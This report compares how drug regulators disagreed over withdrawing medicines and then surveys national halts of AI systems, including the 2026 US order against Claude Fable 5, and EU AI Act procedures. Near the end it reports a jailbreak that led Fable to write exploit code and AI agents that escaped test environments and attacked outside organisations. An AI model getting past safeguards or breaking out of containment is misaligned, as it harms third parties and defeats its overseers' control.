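Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, listed 166 drugs that had left the American market since 1955. They classified 88 as discontinued by the manufacturer and 78 as withdrawn by the FDA. They then searched European databases for all 166 and found no entry for 130, which may never have had a European licence or may have lost it long ago.

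Twenty-seven of the drugs were on sale in at least one EU country. Two of these had apparently returned to the American market, which leaves 25 available in the EU but not in the United States. Manufacturers had discontinued ten of the 25, often for commercial reasons, so they are poor evidence of disagreement between regulators. The maker of the anaesthetic thiopental, for example, stopped selling it in the United States because prisons were using it in executions.

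The other 15 are more likely to be splits, since the FDA had withdrawn them, mostly over serious safety problems. But even these may not be, because some of the FDA's withdrawals date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the study did not check whether a European regulator had ever reviewed the same evidence. The two groups are also not clearly separate. Bindel and Seifert count troglitazone as an FDA withdrawal, although the company formally withdrew it at the agency's request.

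In *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals*, Hakariya, Ozaki and Tanimoto (2025) studied seven cancer drugs that had each lost American approval for one type of cancer but kept it in Japan. The FDA had given these uses accelerated approval, the same conditional route as for Ixchiq, because of signs such as shrinking tumours. Japanese specialist societies still recommended four of the seven.

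| Drug and cancer | Why the American approval ended | Likely reason for the Japanese recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemtuzumab ozogamicin, acute myeloid leukaemia | No proven benefit in a later trial; fatal liver damage | An option for patients who cannot have standard chemotherapy |
| Gefitinib, lung cancer | Patients did not live longer | Recommended only for tumours with a particular mutation, a use the FDA itself approved in 2015 |
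| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | Patients did not live longer | Delayed the growth of the cancer |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | No benefit in a trial with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel | Patients lived 7.5 months longer in a trial with another form of paclitaxel |

Gemtuzumab ozogamicin comes closest to a split because it was the only drug that raised a safety question. The FDA approved it again in 2017 at a lower dose, while Japan kept the higher dose that the United States had abandoned. For most of the others, the dispute was about whether the drug helped patients. Two of the three drugs that Japanese guidelines did not recommend had lost American approval because the companies could not complete the required trials.

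Different rules explain part of this. Japan does not require such confirmatory trials, and its officials rarely withdraw a drug, preferring to change the label or narrow its use. Hakariya and colleagues found the decisions on both sides generally acceptable, because the decisions depended largely on which outcomes each regulator considered and how much risk it would tolerate. But the researchers thought Japan should explain better why it had kept gemtuzumab ozogamicin.

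### What rate the data support

None of these studies reports how often regulators split, but their figures put an upper limit on it. If two countries each withdraw about 2% of their drugs for safety reasons, then at most about 4% of the drugs sold in both can have been withdrawn in only one. The share would reach 4% only if the two countries never withdrew the same drug. Regulators therefore never split in this way over most medicines, though the limit doesn't cover temporary suspensions such as the pauses of AstraZeneca's vaccine.

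Disagreement is much more common among drugs that at least one country has withdrawn. Of the 95 drugs linked to deaths, at least 16 (17%) stayed on sale somewhere after other countries had withdrawn them. The number could be as high as 69 (73%) if every drug not recorded as withdrawn worldwide stayed on sale somewhere. But these figures cover the whole world, and with that many countries, at least one is likely to differ from the rest.

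The American and European figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. The 15 drugs still on sale in the EU are 19% of the 78 that the FDA withdrew. The average member state could sell anywhere from 0.7% of the 78, if each of the 15 is on sale in only one of the 27 states, to 19%, if each is on sale in all of them. The rate would be higher if it covered only drugs that the member state had once licensed, and lower if it left out cases in which the two sides had different evidence. The regulators could therefore have disagreed on a very small share of withdrawn drugs, or on a fifth of them or more.

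## What explains the splits

The surveys record which drugs were withdrawn from which markets, but rarely why two regulators disagreed. The five cases are better documented, and eight explanations have come up in them.

In the table, an explanation is supported if the two sides differed in a way that could have led them to different decisions. It is contradicted if they did not differ in that way, if the difference should have led to the opposite decisions, or if it could hardly have decided the matter. A supported explanation fits the case but may not be the true one. The row for AstraZeneca's vaccine covers the pauses of March 2021, not the later age limits.

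| Case | Legal tools | Alternatives and medical practice | Number of users | Patients at different risk | Attitude to unproven harm | Institutional pressure | Imitation | Evidence less shared than claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troglitazone (Britain, US) | Contradicted | Supported | Supported | Unknown | Supported | Unknown | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Rosiglitazone (EU, US) | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Supported | Unknown | Contradicted | Contradicted |
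| Pioglitazone (France, EU) | Contradicted | Unknown | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| AstraZeneca vaccine (states that paused, states that did not) | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unknown | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Unknown |
| Ixchiq (US, EU) | Contradicted | Unknown | Contradicted | Supported | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |

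No explanation fits all five cases, and legal tools, which officials on both sides of the Atlantic blamed in 2010, fit none.

### Legal tools

Differences in legal powers don't explain these splits, because regulators with the same powers also made different decisions. Pioglitazone is the clearest example. France and Germany had the same EU licence and emergency power, but France stopped the drug's use while Germany only advised doctors not to start new patients on it. In March 2021, EU member states again had the same powers, and about 17 of the 27 paused the AstraZeneca vaccine. The FDA relaxed its limit on Ixchiq, then suspended the licence 16 days later under the same law.

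Rosiglitazone is harder to dismiss, because the two agencies' powers really did differ. Even so, each could have done roughly what the other did.

The law probably matters more when regulators agree to keep a drug but must decide how to restrict it. *Safety driven regulatory actions from 2010 to 2015* (Tiago, 2017), a master's thesis from Lisbon, suggests that American and European regulators may have acted differently on valproate because their monitoring systems and regulatory instruments differed. Valproate is an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children.

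### Alternatives, users and risk

If access to alternatives explains the splits, regulators whose patients have good alternatives should withdraw a drug first, and others should follow when their own patients get them. Troglitazone is the best test, and the FDA did act after two newer glitazones had been on sale for some months. Denmark's decision to permanently stop using the AstraZeneca vaccine in April 2021 also fits, because other vaccines were available. Rosiglitazone doesn't fit, because both Americans and Europeans could take pioglitazone instead. The agencies differed in how much they valued having a second glitazone.

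Internal records suggest that differences in the alternative treatments available are a fairly rare cause of disagreement. *Considering Global Development?* compares how the FDA and the EMA handled requests for extra support for promising new drugs under their Breakthrough Therapy and PRIME schemes. The researchers checked the agencies' own files for 58 products on which the outcomes differed. The agencies had received different data in only seven cases and had reached different decisions on the same data in the other 51. The researchers traced four of those 51 differences to the treatments available in each region and 13 to the policies of the two schemes. A mistake over such a request is much less serious than a mistaken withdrawal, so the agencies may take more care over withdrawals.

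The number of users doesn't consistently explain the splits, even though stopping a drug is more disruptive where more people take it. This explanation fits troglitazone, which far more Americans than Britons took. But France stopped pioglitazone when about 3.5 of every 1,000 inhabitants were taking it, a higher share than the 2.2 of every 1,000 Americans who had taken troglitazone by the time British sales ended. The explanation doesn't fit Ixchiq either, because Americans had received about 22,900 doses and the rest of the world about 28,500, so the EU can't have had many more users than the US, which suspended the vaccine.

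Patients can also differ in how likely a medicine is to harm them and in how much they lose without it. Ixchiq is the best test of this explanation because the United States and Europe were vaccinating such different people. American travellers could avoid an outbreak and residents of La Réunion could not, which gave the FDA more reason to suspend the vaccine. But the reported risk for younger people was lower in the United States than elsewhere, which gave European regulators more reason to worry. Britain and Canada both vaccinate mainly travellers, but Britain later withdrew the vaccine and Canada kept it. So travel explains at most some of the disagreement, and it can't explain why the FDA changed its mind in August.

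The older age of British recipients helps to explain why Britain reacted less strongly than Germany during the vaccine pauses, but it doesn't explain why Belgium kept vaccinating even though it knew about the German cases.

### Attitudes to unproven harm

Regulators may agree about the evidence but differ over how much proof of harm they need before acting. Rosiglitazone is the best test of this because the FDA's advisers voted separately on the evidence and on what to do about it. According to Pouwels and van Grootheest, 21 of the 33 advisers thought the data raised a significant concern about heart disease with rosiglitazone compared with pioglitazone. Only 12 voted for withdrawal, so at least nine of those who were concerned did not.

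Agreeing in advance on an acceptable level of risk would reduce this kind of disagreement but not end it. In 2008 the FDA proposed that makers of new diabetes drugs rule out an 80% increase in heart risk before approval and a 30% increase afterwards. Rosiglitazone would have failed both tests on Nissen and Wolski's first meta-analysis, where the confidence interval for heart attacks extended to a 98% increase, but passed both on the main outcome of the RECORD trial, where the upper limit was 16%. Regulators would still have had to decide which study and which outcome to rely on.

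Pioglitazone does not fit this explanation, because France and the CHMP agreed about the risk and disagreed about the benefits.

### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

The splits don't support the common belief that European regulators are simply more cautious than American ones. Four of the five halts began in Europe, but the EMA opposed two of them, in 2011 and 2021, so those were disagreements among Europeans. In the three transatlantic splits, European regulators were more cautious twice and the FDA once, in 2025. The EMA also lifted its ban on combining rosiglitazone with insulin in 2007, just as the FDA was warning doctors against the combination.

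In 2010, Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, explained to The Hospitalist why the agency had taken ten years to suspend rosiglitazone. He said nearly every drug produces early signals of heart problems, and if regulators heeded them all, "we'd probably not have a single drug for our patients on the market".

Scholars have also debated why governments differ in how they regulate risks in general. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, claimed in a 2012 book that the United States regulated health, safety and environmental risks more strictly than Europe until about 1990, after which Europe became stricter. He attributed the change to public opinion, political leaders' preferences and new criteria for judging policy.

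Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that Vogel picked cases that happened to fit his argument. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored how early and how strictly each side regulated them between 1970 and 2004. For about a third of the risks, the two sides were equally cautious throughout. Only five showed the reversal Vogel described. With a sample of 100, the true share could be as high as about 11%, which would still be a minor pattern.

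Vogel objected that his claim covered only important risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues found that businesses had caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, and the five reversals made up 6% of these. His point about importance is harder to settle because nobody has weighted the sample by harm. But Wiener and colleagues note that after 1990 the United States was more cautious than Europe about tobacco and fine-particle pollution, two of the deadliest risks in either book.

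The two sides of this debate mostly agree on medicines. Both books find that Europe and the United States converged in how they approve new drugs. Wiener and colleagues add that the FDA was more cautious than Europe about blood donation. It adopted stricter rules to keep the human form of mad cow disease out of transfusions, and officially called them precautionary. None of this is direct evidence about withdrawals, and the sample ends before four of the five splits.

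Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, tested five explanations for the differences between the United States and Europe: sensible adaptation to circumstances, political systems, perceptions of risk, trade protection and legal systems. None was sufficient, and they concluded that the particular risk mattered more than broad differences between the two systems. The five medicines support the same conclusion. The more cautious decision is not necessarily right, and Vogel, in *The politics of precaution*, leaves readers to judge whose rules do more good.

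Individual officials can differ in how much proof they want, even if regulators on different continents don't differ overall. This is hard to test, because often the only evidence of an official's attitude is the decision it is meant to explain. The FDA's two offices are an exception, since each took a position on rosiglitazone in 2007 and kept it when new evidence appeared in 2010.

### Pressure on the regulators

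An agency's reluctance to admit that it was wrong to approve a drug may help explain the dispute inside the FDA over rosiglitazone, but it can't explain why Europe and the United States differed. The FDA office that wanted to keep the drug on the market was the one that handles approvals. Pouwels and van Grootheest cite a proposal by Silvio Garattini, an Italian pharmacologist, to separate approval from safety monitoring. In Europe, the CHMP had also supported licensing the drug, yet it recommended suspension just six months after it had recommended renewal.

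France's suspension of pioglitazone in 2011 is the best test of whether a recent scandal makes a regulator stricter. It came soon after the Mediator affair, but the licensing committee never gave the scandal as a reason.

The clearest evidence of political direction comes from Italy, where a senior health official called the 2021 pause a political decision. The change of director at the FDA's biologics centre may point to political direction in the Ixchiq decision, but a new director can also read the same evidence differently in good faith.

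Critics of the FDA usually point to its closeness to industry. After the agency approved two diet drugs, Sidney Wolfe asked in Public Citizen's *Are Americans more resistant to the risks of medicines than Europeans?* whether the EMA was instead more resistant to drug companies than the FDA. Another possibility is that two agencies agree about the risk and are equally independent of companies, but value a drug's benefits differently. Wolfe's contrast also fits Ixchiq badly, since the FDA suspended the vaccine over the company's objections while the EMA kept it. Closeness to industry may still have mattered with troglitazone, because the FDA removed a reviewer who was critical of the drug after the company complained.

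### Imitation and unshared evidence

Regulators who copy one another should act close together in time, without new evidence of their own. The vaccine pauses are the best test of this, and Italy's decision to stay in line with Germany comes closest to clear imitation. Action in one country often had only weak effects elsewhere, although an EMA representative once said that "any action taken in one territory has repercussions on the rest of the world", according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EMA and FDA extend cooperation pharmacovigilance*. The FDA kept troglitazone after British sales ended, and the CHMP kept pioglitazone after France stopped it. Germany issued its advice on pioglitazone a day after the French decision, so it may have copied France or reacted to the same study.

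Imitation also makes decisions more alike, so it can explain a split only if some regulators copy and others refuse to.

If a split arose because one side lacked evidence, it should end once both sides have the same evidence. The Ixchiq vaccine is the best test, because the four reports that the FDA cited reached its database either just days before the EMA lifted its restriction on the vaccine or afterwards. That timing could explain why the agencies reached different decisions in August 2025, but not why the EU has still kept the vaccine now that the FDA has described those reports publicly. With rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, both sides had the main studies when they decided.

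### Whether contact has reduced disagreement

The FDA and the EMA have been able to share confidential evidence, including unredacted commercial information, since they and the European Commission signed an arrangement on 12 September 2003, according to EMA's *20 years EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation* (2023). By 2023 they had 31 "clusters", in each of which experts from both agencies regularly discuss one subject. *Are the European Medicines Agency, US Food and Drug Administration, and Other...* (Teixeira, Kweder and Saint-Raymond, 2019) describes contact between the agencies as almost daily.

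A cluster on drug safety has met since 2014. EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster* (2026) sets out its current terms. The two agencies and their Canadian and Japanese counterparts tell each other about planned action before they decide or publish. They hold regular calls between the PRAC's monthly meetings. Each call lasts up to two hours and normally covers no more than six topics, though they can add urgent ones. The aim is to inform each region's own assessment and help coordinate action, including the timing of announcements.

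The agencies don't necessarily want to reach the same decision. Gerald Dal Pan, then head of the FDA's safety office, wrote that "transparency, rather than harmonized outcome, is the primary goal" of sharing information (quoted in Brennan, 2019, *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*). In 2010, after extensive contact over rosiglitazone, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency announced different decisions on the same day.

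Cooperation between the EMA and FDA may have brought their approval decisions closer together. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) compared decisions on 107 new medicines between 2014 and 2016 and found that the agencies agreed on more than 90%. When they disagreed, the most common reason was that they had reached different conclusions about how well the drug worked, followed by differences in trial data. An EMA official attributed the high rate of agreement to the agencies' cooperation since 2003.

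The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It was the agencies' first comparison of this kind, so no earlier figure shows whether agreement has risen. Also, most applications that reach a decision are approved. If each agency approved 95% of them, the two would agree on about 90% even if their decisions were unrelated.

Agreement was lower on the requests for extra support. When a similar American scheme for regenerative medicines is included, the outcomes matched for 112 of 176 products (64%), and about half would have matched by chance. Evidence on drugs this early in development is limited, so the threshold rule would predict more disagreement here, but the two schemes also have different rules, which could explain some of it.

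Regulators agree even less often about safety warnings. Brennan reports a study of warnings from 2007 to 2016 about 680 risks of particular drugs. Britain's MHRA had warned about 52% of the risks of drugs approved in its country, Canada's regulator 50%, the FDA 41% and Australia's regulator 30%. *Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health* (Bhasale 2020) reports that all four regulators had warned about only 40 (7%) of the 573 risks of medicines approved in all four countries. Dal Pan objected that regulators use different kinds of warning and that their main tool is a change to the label, so the study probably understates how much they agree.

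Even when all four regulators warned of the same harm, their warnings sometimes differed. *Safety warnings on the same harmful effects of medicines* compares 160 such warnings, 40 from each regulator. Canada's regulator mentioned deaths in 20 of its warnings and the MHRA in 15.

Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether contact between regulators has prevented splits over withdrawals, because the safety cluster itself produces only agendas and action points, and members may not disclose without permission what other members have shared.

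### Two agreements, and the problem of choosing splits

This report selected all five cases because regulators disagreed, which limits what the cases can show. Suppose political pressure is present in 60% of all decisions about dangerous drugs. It would then be present in about three of every five splits even if it had never changed a decision. To find out whether it causes splits, researchers would need to know how often it is present when regulators agree. With eight explanations and only five cases, some combination will always seem to fit. The objection that Wiener and colleagues raise against Vogel's choice of cases applies here too.

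Two cases in which regulators agreed provide a rough check. According to Zeitoun and colleagues, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain all withdrew efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, and sitaxentan, which treated high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The four countries had issued different warnings beforehand. Only France had posted a letter about nerve damage from efalizumab. Three of the four later posted one about a rare brain infection, and all four withdrew the drug about three months after that. Only Spain had posted a letter about sitaxentan, about a month before the drug's withdrawal.

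These countries had different health systems, politics and habits of warning doctors, so such differences don't produce a split by themselves. They probably matter mainly when the balance of benefit and harm is close. A company can also settle the matter by withdrawing its drug from every market, which leaves regulators little to disagree about. Sitaxentan's manufacturer withdrew the drug because of liver damage, according to Bindel and Seifert. Troglitazone had different sellers in Britain and the United States, and only one of them stopped selling it in 1997.

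The check is limited because both drugs had EU-wide licences, which make agreement among member states much easier, and because neither case shows whether Europe and the United States would have agreed.

### Explanations that survive

Neither differences in regulators' legal powers nor a consistent European tendency towards caution can be the main cause of these splits. The large number of people taking troglitazone may have delayed its withdrawal in the United States, but France acted on pioglitazone even though it also had many users. Regulators copying one another explains some of the vaccine pauses but little about the other splits.

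Two explanations are better supported. Regulators wanted different amounts of proof before acting, most clearly over rosiglitazone and in the first days of the vaccine pauses. They also valued a medicine's benefits differently. Sometimes their patients' circumstances differed, as with Denmark's other vaccines or the residents of La Réunion. But with rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, there was no clear difference in what patients needed.

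The public record can't show whether those judgments were sincere or a response to pressure. The French committee would have voted to suspend pioglitazone whether it saw little use for the drug or feared another scandal. Likewise, an FDA director who wanted more proof that Ixchiq worked would have made the same decision as one who was following a political line. With troglitazone, a high opinion of the drug, a large number of users and loyalty to an earlier approval all gave the FDA reasons to wait. Separating such motives would take records that regulators seldom publish, such as each member's reasons for a vote or an estimate of benefit and harm written before the decision.

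## National halts of AI systems so far, and the law on disagreements between states

Governments have halted AI systems only a few times. Most of these halts were based on concerns about privacy or harmful content, not on evidence that a system could do something dangerous. The main exception is an American order from June 2026 against Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic.

### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

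On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT, the US company OpenAI's chatbot, exposed some users' data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry in response to press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The Garante based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows a national authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model, produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages. The authority's president issued the order alone under an urgency rule, and it would have lapsed if the full board had not ratified it.

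OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and ask users their age. The Garante promised to suspend its earlier order if OpenAI complied by 30 April (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*), and the service returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI appealed.

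No other EU country stopped ChatGPT, although all applied the same privacy law to the same service. The French and Spanish authorities opened inquiries, and on 13 April the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads, but OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so each authority could act alone. As with pioglitazone, authorities with the same powers made different decisions. They disagreed mainly about whether the problems were urgent enough to stop the service while they investigated.

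### DeepSeek, 2025

In January 2025 a free chatbot app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded in the world. The company stored users' data in China, and authorities in several countries questioned whether that was lawful or safe.

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante (Italy) | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | The app had already left Italian app stores |
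| Australian government | 4 February | Banned DeepSeek on government devices | The public could still use it |
| Personal Information Protection Commission (South Korea) | 15 February | Had DeepSeek pause new downloads | Downloads resumed on 28 April |
| Berlin data protection authority | 27 June | Reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content | The two companies had to decide whether to remove them |

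Italy's Garante again used its power under the GDPR to limit data processing, two days after asking DeepSeek for information. The company had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which the Garante found wholly insufficient.

The South Korean pause was formally voluntary, like the British and American withdrawals of troglitazone. The commission recommended it, and DeepSeek accepted after admitting that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

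The Berlin authority acted more slowly. In May it asked DeepSeek either to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its apps from German app stores. When the company did neither, the authority reported the apps to Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that receives such a report must examine it and decide on it, but does not have to remove the app.

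The Australian ban, by contrast, was meant to protect official information, so it was not a judgment on whether the public should have the app. Taiwan also barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek, citing security.

None of these measures could withdraw the model, because DeepSeek had published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers could run a copy without sending data to China, which would remove most of the privacy problem. But if the concern had been a dangerous capability, removing the app would have done little to stop anyone determined to use that capability.

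### Grok, January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Around the turn of the year, users used it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. The results were public on X, so governments everywhere could see much the same evidence.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action | What followed |
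|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block conditionally on 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | 12 January | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act | Grok stayed available |
| European Commission | 26 January | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act | Grok stayed available |

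Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok under their general powers over online content. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI earlier in January and considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines also blocked Grok for several days in mid-January. All three governments restored access after the companies promised or introduced tighter controls.

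The Commission's investigation covered manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). European and Asian officials therefore largely agreed that the images were harmful, but differed over whether to leave the service running during an investigation. Blocking first was quick and easy to reverse, and it gave the companies a reason to change the product. It also stopped people from using Grok for ordinary purposes, though the loss was small because they could use other chatbots.

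### The American order against Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The order relied on export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends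 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of those controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit.

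Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that such a narrow finding could not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models from every leading company. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported wider criticism of the order.

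Anthropic was defending its own product, and it tested only what was in one report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable has the same underlying abilities, so its safety depends heavily on its safeguards, and officials could reasonably fear that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one. But the letter gave no specific reasons, and Anthropic had at first received the evidence only verbally, so outsiders can't tell whether officials feared this technique or a wider failure of the safeguards.

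Anthropic then trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department told the company that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos returned only to approved users. If Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing unusual, blocking it removed little danger, and it is unclear why that was enough to end the halt.

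The two sides had also clashed before. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. As with the FDA's suspension of Ixchiq, this history raises the possibility of political pressure but does not prove it.

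Other governments had no decision to make, because Anthropic had already switched the model off in their countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access without their government deciding anything. A drug regulator's halt applies only in its own territory, and other countries can usually keep using the medicine. A government that controls a model's developer and servers can cut off the rest of the world when it halts the model, so disagreements between governments may never become visible.

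### Measures from October to December 2026

Governments' measures in the autumn were narrower. In October the Swedish government reportedly blocked ChatGPT and Claude (Euronews, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why*, 2026), but only on government computers, so the public could still use both.

In November Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded X to stop training its models on personal data that its Grok Bot agent had collected, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching the web. The halt applied only to this use of the data, because the commission did not object to the agent's operation.

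American states may become another source of disagreement. Florida has taken OpenAI to court over ChatGPT, and Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, reports that state governments can already limit who uses AI, what it does and where people use it. If several states used that power differently, Americans could face different AI rules from state to state, which doesn't happen with medicines because the FDA decides for the whole country.

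Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban gives every member state the same rule for the kind of images at issue in the Grok case.

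### How the EU settles a disagreement over an AI system

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, passed in 2024. The Act also has a procedure for when one member state restricts an AI system and another disagrees.

The EU AI Act's procedure begins under Article 79, when a national authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct the fault, withdraw the system from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law requires it, according to the copy of the article at SpringLex (2024).

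If the company does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay, with the evidence of the breach, the nature of the risk and the company's arguments. The other states must report any measures of their own, further information and objections.

If neither another state nor the Commission objects in time, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other states must restrict the system too. If a state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company under Article 81, then decides whether the measure is justified.

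| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Another state objects | Within three months of receiving the notification | Within 30 days |
| Commission decides | Within six months of the notification | Within 60 days |

If the Commission upholds the measure, all member states must take "appropriate restrictive measures", such as ordering withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. If it rejects the measure, the first state must lift it.

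Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a national authority orders a company to fix software that screens job applicants unfairly. The company has until 22 March at the latest. Suppose it does nothing, and that day the authority bans the software and notifies the other national authorities. They can object until 22 June, and the Commission must decide by 22 September, so two states could lawfully treat the same software differently for six months. Even after that, they might choose different restrictions, because the Act requires only that the measures be appropriate.

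Articles 79 and 81 have applied since 2 August 2026, but for now national authorities can use them mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of transparency duties, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most of the Act's detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reports.

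The procedure would also not have covered most of the earlier halts. Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek rested on the GDPR, which has its own rules for settling disagreements between authorities. The new ban would cover images like those Grok produced, but national authorities might not be responsible for enforcing it. Recent amendments give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, exclusive competence over certain systems built into very large online platforms, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*. Grok on X is probably one of these systems.

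### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into other products. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, which it does through the AI Office. A member state that is worried about such a model can ask the Commission to act, but this part of the Act gives the state no emergency power of its own.

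Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. Oddly, the article does not repeat this condition for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and it can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

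The article refers to requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission had not used these powers to restrict a model by early December. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests asked, among other things, how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release.

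In July two companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

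The Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the questions went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

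A recall would not fit these incidents well. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, and taking a model off the European market would not stop an American company from testing it in the United States. The Act also has exemptions for research, although Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. The AI Office may lack the staff for several large cases at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

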